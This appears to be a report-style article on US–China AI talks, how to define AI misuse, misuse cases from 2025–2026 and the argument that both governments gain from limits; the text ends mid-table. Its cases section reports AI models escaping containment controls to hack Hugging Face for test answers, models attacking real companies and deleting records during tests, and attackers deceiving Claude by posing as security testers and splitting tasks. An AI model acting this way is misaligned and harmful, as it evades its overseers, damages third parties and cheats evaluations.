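# US–China negotiations on AI misuse and risk

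## The talks so far and the terms they use

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since November 2023 the two governments have talked, with long gaps, about the dangers of AI. They have agreed that people, not machines, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, set up a forum for exchanging views on AI, and promised each other a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents. By the American account, they have also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions more widely. They have no treaty and no agreed way to check on each other. How these talks have gone and who has run them strongly affect what further limits the two governments could accept on misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm.

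Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as refusals, filters and account checks. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and altering them can often remove the safeguards. The best open-weight models now come from China, so any deal on misuse has to address them. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing it on a huge scale, while Chinese officials treat it as ordinary engineering.

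In diplomacy, a confidence-building measure is a step, such as notifying the other side or exchanging information, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may have. Most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI consists of such measures. A Track II dialogue is a series of talks between experts and former officials who do not formally represent their governments.

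### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. AI was a minor item at the summit, which was mostly about restoring contact between the two militaries and curbing the fentanyl trade. The AI talks began six months later.

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a group that included people from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions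 on their AI sector, chiefly the export controls on advanced chips. American officials had told reporters before the meeting that those controls were not up for negotiation. Both governments called the exchange constructive, but they issued no joint statement and set no date for a second session.

"Misuse" entered the official talks as an American accusation against China. By September 2026, Chinese officials were using the word for something the two countries should prevent together. This is a considerable change, though it may reflect diplomatic courtesy as much as agreement.

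The first real commitment came from the leaders, outside the Geneva channel. On 16 November 2024, nine weeks before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Official talks then lapsed. The Trump administration held no second Geneva session, and the two governments' dealings in 2025 were mostly about tariffs and rare earths. When Donald Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the Chinese side listed AI among several promising fields for cooperation but went no further. Track II dialogue continued. In July 2025, for example, Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai under the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Such meetings do not bind anyone, but they keep participants in contact and can develop ideas that officials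 later adopt.

### The return to official talks in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two leaders evidently reached some agreement on AI there, because on 25 July the Chinese Foreign Ministry spoke of carrying out their "important consensus" on the subject, in a statement published by a state news portal (*外交部：中方愿同美方一道，在人工智能领域落实好两国元首重要共识*, 2026). The phrase is standard in Chinese diplomacy and reveals little about what they agreed. Officials from the two countries also discussed AI in July. The Chinese participants defended distillation as a standard technique in those talks, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

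AI became part of the trade talks in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. The talks lasted about eight hours, according to ifeng's *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”* (2026), which carries the views of the Phoenix TV commentator Lü Ningsi. By Lü's account, the Americans had proposed discussing AI and setting up a mechanism for notifying each other of trouble, and had made clear that the discussion would not cover export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The US had also excluded these controls from the Geneva talks, under a different administration.

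Both sides released few details after the meeting. Bessent told reporters that they would meet again but gave no further details (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers trade first and then gives AI a single sentence. Lü saw this as the usual difference between the two sides, with American officials liking to advertise concrete results and Chinese officials preferring to stress principles and avoid fixing details early.

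On 24 September a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman called the New York conversation the "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier, so New York was first only within the trade mechanism, which was then in its eighth round. Yet in the texts they published two days later, the two governments refer to the "next" exchange, as if New York had been the first overall.

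### The September texts

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse, according to the Chinese readout cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to an Associated Press (AP) report that ABC News published as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

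Each government published its own list of results. The American list, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), appeared late on Friday 25 September. The Chinese list followed on Saturday, with AI seventh of its eight points. Its English version is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each list has three sentences on AI, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages.

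| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
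| Direct line | a channel for "SI incidents" | a channel for "AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the two versions are nearly translations of each other, and both sides must have worked from a shared draft. The difference between "by" and "in" may be an accident of drafting, but the Chinese wording commits the two sides to an exchange during November, while the American wording sets a deadline that an earlier meeting would also have met.

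The passages on AI that both governments published commit them to exchanging views on risks and benefits and to setting up a channel. Neither passage contains the word "misuse" or any detail on how often the forum will meet or who will sit in it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue mechanisms and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). The commitment to act together against misuse therefore rests on Chinese accounts of the conversation.

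"Super intelligence", or SI, has been the Trump administration's official term for AI in general since September 2026. Trump dislikes calling the technology "artificial". The term covers systems of any capability, so an "SI incident" in the American text could involve an ordinary model. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a hypothetical system far better than any human at nearly everything.

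The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When a reporter asked about the wording on 26 September, China's Foreign Ministry replied that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American formulation, according to *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) from the Guangzhou news outlet 羊城派 (Yangcheng Pai). The ministry did not explicitly confirm that China had agreed to use the term, and it used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence in the same answer.

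Using two names for the technology does little harm in a forum that exchanges views. But a binding text would have to define the technology in both languages, and its drafters could not assume that a Chinese lawyer would read the literal translation of "super intelligence" as including a chatbot.

### November and the missing session

The talks leading up to the promised November exchange were mostly about trade. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on the evening of 6 November, Beijing time. Xinhua's *何立峰与美财长、贸易代表视频通话* (2026) does not mention AI, but says the Chinese side expressed serious concern about recent US economic restrictions.

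Bessent then set out what the Americans wanted in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit body in New York. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, whose purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, and that he mentioned the direct channel for alerts. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) gave Chinese viewers much the same agenda. It is the most specific programme either government has put forward for the forum, and every part of it could work as a confidence-building measure. Bessent also warned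 against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. In September, Trump had been openly reluctant to add new guardrails, arguing that they might make the United States lose its lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. In this account, each leader used his own side's name for the technology. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,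 Bessent says* (2026).

The dialogue itself probably did not meet in November as a session of delegations with an agenda, or at least not in public. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen covers what the leaders said to each other and mentions no separate AI meeting, and Reuters' report of the CNBC interview describes an understanding between presidents. Wang Yi's long briefing on the APEC summit did touch on AI, but the passages on APEC's own results in Xinhua's *中方如何评价中俄美元首会晤，王毅回应* (2026) treat it as a source of jobs, better public services and growth for the region. No separate session appears to have been announced by early December. Aides may well have talked on the margins, since Bessent made the trip. Most likely, the two governments let the leaders' conversation replace the exchange they had promised, in which case the comparison of testing methods that Bessent had described nine days earlier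 has not yet taken place.

Trump and Xi could next meet at the G20 summit in mid-December, at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. It would be their fourth meeting in 2026. The September sentences on the dialogue contain no date after November, so they don't oblige the two sides to bring anything on AI to Miami. But in Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, which could include AI.

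### Who runs the talks

The September passages name no ministry on either side, so the leads must be inferred from practice. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, reporting the Commerce Ministry's briefing, identifies He Lifeng and Bessent as the two leads for the AI dialogue and says the ministry promised to handle the follow-up within the trade mechanism. Greer, the US trade representative, takes part alongside Bessent. The Chinese Foreign Ministry still speaks for the policy in public. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to keep up exchanges through the inter-governmental dialogue, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. China had taken the same position on the UN in Geneva.

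Since 2024, responsibility for the talks has moved from the National Security Council and the State Department to the Treasury on the US side, and from a department head in the Foreign Ministry to a vice-premier on the Chinese side. Bessent and He can reach their presidents and already have a reason to meet every few weeks, whereas the Geneva channel met only once.

The talks may lose expertise. The Chinese team in Geneva included people from the internet regulator and the science ministry, whereas public accounts of the New York talks name only economic and trade officials. Exchanging methods for testing models before release would require people who test models, and it is not clear who they would be. The two armed forces are working on a separate memorandum about crisis communication. The Chinese list of September mentions it in a paragraph after the eight numbered points. Yet the Treasury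 secretary announced an understanding on AI in military decisions, speaking on a business channel.

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on concessions on another. An official who negotiates tariffs, rare earths and AI with the same counterpart can easily trade one for another, or hold one up over another. There is little sign of this so far. The Chinese list has AI and tariffs as separate items, with no condition joining them, and Bessent said in an interview after Shenzhen that competition would not affect the military understanding. But Bessent also discussed the limits on chip sales to China in that interview, and He Lifeng's side had protested to him and Greer about American restrictions two weeks before. Beijing has linked issues in the past, suspending consultations on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

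The nearer danger is probably that the tariff truce will expire. It was due to end on 10 November, and the leaders extended it by only two months when they met in Washington. Unless they extend it again, it will lapse around 10 January 2027, within a month of the Miami summit. If the trade talks broke down then, the AI dialogue would lose the meetings it depends on, even if the two governments had no dispute about AI.

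## What counts as misuse of AI

The Chinese accounts of the September summit do not define "misuse" or "abuse". The narrow meaning of misuse, deliberate use of AI to cause harm, is probably the most useful for a negotiation. A person must choose the use, and the harm must be their goal or a means to it. An extortionist, for example, mostly wants money but harms the victim on purpose to get it. Stealing a model is a different offence, but deliberately using the stolen model to cause harm is misuse.

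Whether a case is misuse depends on intent. Knowing who acted and whose model they used helps identify the government or company that could have prevented the harm.

### Where misuse ends

In an accident, an AI system does harm because of an error or a faulty set-up. In a loss of control, the system works around the limits its operators set, and they fail to stop it in time. Nobody wants the harm in either case. Governments can forbid and punish misuse, whereas accidents require better testing, stronger containment and quick warnings to those affected.

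Military use is harder to separate from misuse because armies cause harm on purpose. The laws of war allow attacks on military targets within limits, so using AI to plan an attack that respects those limits is not in itself misuse. An AI-assisted attack aimed at civilians would be misuse.

Peacetime espionage is hard to classify under this scheme. No treaty bans it outright, but most countries punish foreigners who spy on them. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a TechCrunch report that the US National Security Agency was preparing Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, for offensive cyber operations. If breaking into a company's systems counts as harm, then Chinese espionage against American companies and American espionage against Chinese companies are both misuse. Neither government is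 likely to accept a text that defines misuse this way.

A definition of misuse should also limit which commercial harms it covers, or it would include ordinary competition. Whether distillation counts is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists it as one of seven areas of harm, alongside cyber operations and biological misuse. But a company that copies a rival's model to sell a cheaper one causes a commercial loss, which is a matter for trade and contract law. Distillation becomes relevant to misuse when the copy lacks the original's safeguards and someone uses it to do harm.

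### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Most of the public evidence about AI misuse comes from two American companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT). Only some of the cases are easy to classify.

| Case | Who acted | Whose model | Did anyone intend harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | A Chinese state-sponsored group, by Anthropic's account | Anthropic's | Yes |
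| Influence campaign in Latin America | Operators apparently based in Russia | OpenAI's | Yes |
| Articles by invented journalists | Operators apparently based in Iran | OpenAI's | Yes |
| Intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face | OpenAI's models, during a test | OpenAI's own | No |
| Intrusions during misconfigured tests | Anthropic's and Google's models | Each company's own | No |
| National surveillance platform in Mali | A consultant probably working with state intelligence | Anthropic's for the design, local models for the operation | Depends on whether state surveillance counts as harm |
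| Virus research through disguised accounts | Working scientists | Anthropic's, and other companies' after refusals | Unknown |

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and made it public that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and it got into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to intrusion and the choice of which data to take.

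The campaign counts as misuse because people made those few decisions, however little time they took. The model was also less reliable than readers might infer from the percentages. It sometimes invented results or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to China but left its evidence out of the report. That would matter a great deal in a negotiation, where the accused government can deny the charge.

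The influence campaigns that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 did harm by deception. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to produce forged leaks and audio scripts, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. Local employees did genuine research for the centre, apparently without knowing who was behind it, so the people who directed them are responsible for the misuse. The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. False stories in established media seem to have reached more people than fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

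American companies' models have carried out intrusions during security tests that nobody intended. The testers had asked them to hack only practice targets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the intrusion. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

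Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later. Until then, Hugging Face had good reason to suspect a hostile attacker. It used a Chinese model running on its own machines to help deal with the breach, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

Anthropic's four incidents occurred after an outside partner built tests in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up left them connected. In one incident, a Claude model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. *Google is the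 latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May after a similar confusion over names, and stopped once it had identified the companies as real. In August, Meta also disclosed an intrusion by one of its models, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

Some of these models wrote reasoning that would look incriminating if a person had written it. One OpenAI agent wrote that its attack was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. This still isn't misuse, because the definition depends on what people intended. Under that definition, the Hugging Face case was a loss of control, and the faulty tests were something between a loss of control and an accident. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving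 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access but had not asked for the unauthorised actions that followed.

### Three hard cases

When a government tolerates a criminal group that uses AI for its own purposes, the group is plainly misusing AI, but the government's responsibility is less clear. Under the usual rule of international law, a state is responsible for a private group's conduct if the group acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, but not if the state merely tolerates the group. In 2015, a UN group of experts with American and Chinese members agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but that norm is voluntary. A bilateral promise not to misuse AI would therefore not cover tolerated groups unless each side also promised to act against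 those the other had identified.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a state has ordered, hired or merely tolerated a group, and account records seldom show which. OpenAI found signs connecting the Latin American campaign to an organisation reported to be a successor to the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group but, as Antoniuk noted, it did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor. Anthropic concluded with only medium confidence that a contractor with Chinese government clients, rather than a government office, had used Claude to write briefings on dissidents. If the clients ordered that work, it counts as use by the state.

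A state is equally guilty of misuse whether it uses its own model or another country's, but the choice affects who can detect the misuse. The 2025 espionage ran on an American company's servers, so the company could detect it and ban the accounts without help from any government. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI did much the same in June 2026 with two clusters of accounts that probably came from China.

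The Mali case shows the limits of banning accounts. A consultant used Claude to build a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the ban did not affect the finished platform because it runs on local models inside Mali.

Several people can share responsibility for harm done with an open-weight model. Suppose a company publishes a model, a stranger removes its safeguards, and a fraudster uses the altered version to cheat pensioners. The fraudster has misused AI, and so has the stranger if the aim was to equip criminals. A researcher who removed the safeguards to study them has not misused AI, and neither has the company that developed the model. But the developer is the only party a government can easily find beforehand, so an agreement that covered only misuse in the strict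 sense would leave out developers, whose choices are the easiest to regulate.

### What AI adds to cyberattacks and biological weapons work

The evidence that AI helps cyberattackers is now strong. Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operation's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, also used Claude. One affiliate used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and stealing data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

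Both states and criminals benefit from misusing AI, and the gap in skill between them is narrowing. According to Anthropic, as reported by CyberScoop, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. CyberScoop also mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools for exploiting software flaws. An earlier Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 similarly found that the most dangerous users stood out more for how well they made AI systems work together than for their own technical skill. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

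These are one company's accounts of its own customers. Anthropic picked the cases in its September report because they were notable, and a sample of banned users cannot show how many attackers use AI or how many attacks would have failed without it. The cases may also understate what is possible, because apart from one instance of distillation, none involved Anthropic's strongest models, which have tighter safeguards. The test intrusions are better evidence of what is possible. Models running with reduced safeguards found unknown flaws in a real company's defences although no one had told them to attack it, and a criminal or a state with a comparable model could order such an attack.

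AI has helped propaganda campaigns less. OpenAI's investigators wrote that the Russian and Iranian campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and much harder to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could help make either a weapon or a vaccine or drug. It withheld their names and countries and wrote that "we do not assert that they intended harm". In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In another case, a researcher studying bird flu got past the regional restrictions, but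 safety filters limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. A third user had the newer Opus 5 model draft an entire grant application on pox viruses in about an hour.

Anthropic reported no attack in any of these cases, and drafting a grant application is far from making a weapon. Tests of its 2025 models put them well below the level at which they could meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research, but Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. This broader judgement is more worrying than the individual cases. It is a statement of uncertainty rather than a measurement of how much the models help, but Anthropic can test them directly.

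The cases also show a weakness in any definition of misuse based on intent. A skilled weapons-maker will ask the same questions as a vaccine researcher and will not reveal the purpose. The user may not know the purpose either. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If such a programme used AI today, its directors would be responsible for the misuse, and the chat records might contain no evidence of it. Rules on biology will probably have to deny certain kinds of help to anyone without approved access, whatever their motives.

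### The two governments' lists of dangers

China has the more complete official list. On 15 September 2025, a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Research bodies and leading companies helped draft the framework (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). It is not binding and covers nearly thirty risks (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is Chinese regulators and developers, which makes it better evidence of real concerns than a document written for diplomats would be.

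DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) shows that the first version, from 2024, already had headings for cyberattacks, crime and the misuse of technology with both civilian and military uses. The second version goes further on the largest dangers, warning in a passage quoted by China Daily that "extremists or terrorists" could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and even to make and use them. It calls for developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. It also warns that open-source models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Its proposed remedy is better assessment of security flaws, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The second version also lists loss of human control and job losses as risks.

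The United States has no single equivalent. The nearest is a profile of generative AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published in July 2024. Its twelve headings include weapons knowledge, information security, privacy, harmful bias and the spread of false content. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a narrower focus on national security, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and weaknesses in AI models. In the same plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its general framework for managing AI risk.

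The US and Chinese lists of AI misuse overlap most on misuse by terrorists and criminals. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in Track II talks with Chinese experts, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that both countries clearly worry about non-state actors using AI to cause biological or cyber harm.

The two countries differ most over political content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in Chinese AI policy it also covers what a model says about politics. China's 2024 framework lists "information and content safety" in the same set of risks as cyberattacks. Chinese rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the state. Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules,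 and they do not expect that to change. The 2025 American plan also addressed political content, calling for Chinese models to be tested for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions.

The US and China would define misuse differently. Anthropic reported that users linked to Chinese police and state security had used Claude for "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. In one case, Claude first refused and then, when asked again, produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Anthropic treats this as misuse and bans the accounts. A Chinese official could call it routine public security work, and could instead see misuse in a chatbot helping a dissident write a leaflet. Chinese officials could therefore read an agreement "to prevent the misuse of AI" with no further detail as an American promise to help police political speech.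 Listing the specific harms covered, such as terrorists' access to weapons knowledge, would avoid that reading.

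## The argument that both governments gain from limits

The usual argument for US–China limits on AI misuse is that they serve both governments' interests. Terrorists, criminals and other groups not acting for a government could use AI to do grave harm in both countries. Both governments should therefore want to keep the most dangerous capabilities from these groups, however little the two trust each other.

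### Where the argument comes from

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard political scientist Graham Allison based this argument on nuclear history. During the Cold War, they wrote, Washington and Moscow each guarded their own weapons against theft. But a weapon stolen from one could also threaten the other, so they found it worthwhile to share their methods for preventing theft. As the two leading nuclear powers, they also both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Kissinger and Allison thought the United States and China were in a similar position with AI, as the only countries able to train the most sophisticated models.

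Kissinger and Allison proposed a private conversation between Biden and Xi around the November 2023 APEC summit in San Francisco. Each leader would explain how he judged the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how he kept its companies from exporting those risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them. Formal negotiations and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would come later. Kissinger and Allison dismissed a pause in AI development and a world regulator, because no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival would use against it. They also admitted that the comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, because private companies lead in AI, the technology moves too fast for long negotiations, and inspectors cannot count software as they count warheads.

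In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect more hostility between the two governments than Kissinger and Allison do, but agree with them about terrorists. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The three expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If a state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would hack its project or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

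Threats of this kind work poorly against terrorists, so *Superintelligence Strategy* also has a plan for nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, help companies protect their models from theft, and press companies to refuse dangerous requests and check who their customers are. Countries would also agree never to release the weights of a model with the skill of an expert virologist. The precedent is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical weapons material in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States did this to protect itself, and Hendrycks and colleagues think China could be persuaded to guard its chips for the same reason.

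More recent American advocates rely less on nuclear history. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) argues that someone could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid "regardless of whether that individual lives in Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it is too dangerous for either side to race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) urged Trump to make an "AI deal" with China part of his legacy as a peacemaker. The administration has used the argument too. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce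 urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

Chinese advocates describe the danger in much the same way. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as risks the two countries share. Sun's colleague Zhou Bo would like the two countries to develop common rules if possible. But Zhou also praises China's emphasis on open-source technology, which an American negotiator might well want to limit.

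### The premises and the objections

1. Misuse by non-state actors could gravely harm both countries.

No known mass-casualty attack has depended on AI, so a sceptic can fairly call this speculation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that AI could give a similar group the knowledge to cause far more harm.

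The reply is plausible, but the evidence is weaker for the danger that the two countries most clearly share. AI clearly helps cyberattackers, but they choose their targets, and an attack on American hospitals need not hurt anyone in China. An engineered virus would probably spread to both countries, but there is less evidence that AI could help someone make one.

2. Neither government can prevent it alone.

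Someone refused by AI companies in the US or China can try a model from the other country. But a government can also protect its own country without asking anyone else to restrict anything. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. By July, the scheme, Project Glasswing, covered 150 organisations, none of them Chinese, in 15 countries.

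Hendrycks and colleagues think defenders will struggle to keep up. Power grids and waterworks often run for years on software that operators can't update without interrupting service, and an engineered virus could spread faster than scientists could develop a vaccine. The case for relying on defense alone is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because a few months' warning lets defenders fix many software flaws.

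3. Limits would reduce the danger.

Singer (2026), an advocate of limits, conceded before the Beijing summit that the two countries could not make AI safe on their own, and that measures such as better security at biological laboratories would have to be global. Attackers could also use models from third countries, or open-weight models that they have already downloaded and nobody can recall.

The reply is that new capabilities usually appear first in frontier models, and that the United States and China together house about 90% of the world's frontier computing power, according to the magazine article *MAD problem*. If both restricted a capability early, they would at least delay its spread. Hendrycks and colleagues see nonproliferation only as a way to gain time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

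4. The competitive cost is smaller than the benefit.

It is doubtful that both governments would gain from limits on open models. Chinese companies release almost all their models openly, to spread them at home and abroad, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to stop as a hidden attempt to hold China back. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 also encourages open models, for their "geostrategic value".

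Advocates reply that the limits can be narrow. Few legitimate customers need a model's help to make a virus deadlier, and a company can check the identity of those who do. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) imagines a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, and argues that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it.

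5. Both governments therefore gain from agreeing.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If restricting access benefits each country whatever the other does, they need no agreement. If each would gain even more by cheating, an agreement might not last. Both possibilities are consistent with everything above, and which one holds depends largely on how much a government gains by being the only one that does not restrict access.

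### A worked example

Suppose that an AI-assisted catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to each country, and that its probability is 10% if neither government restricts access to some dangerous capability, 8% if only one does and 2% if both do. One country's restriction achieves little by itself because attackers can use the other country's models. Multiplying harm by probability gives each country an expected loss of 10, 8 or 2 units.

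If only one government adopts limits, the other also gains an advantage, g, perhaps through faster research or more customers, and the government with limits loses the same amount. The numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with g.

| Advantage from holding out alone (g) | If the other side restricts | If the other side does not | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | restrict: −2; hold out: −7 | restrict: −9; hold out: −10 | restrict in both cases |
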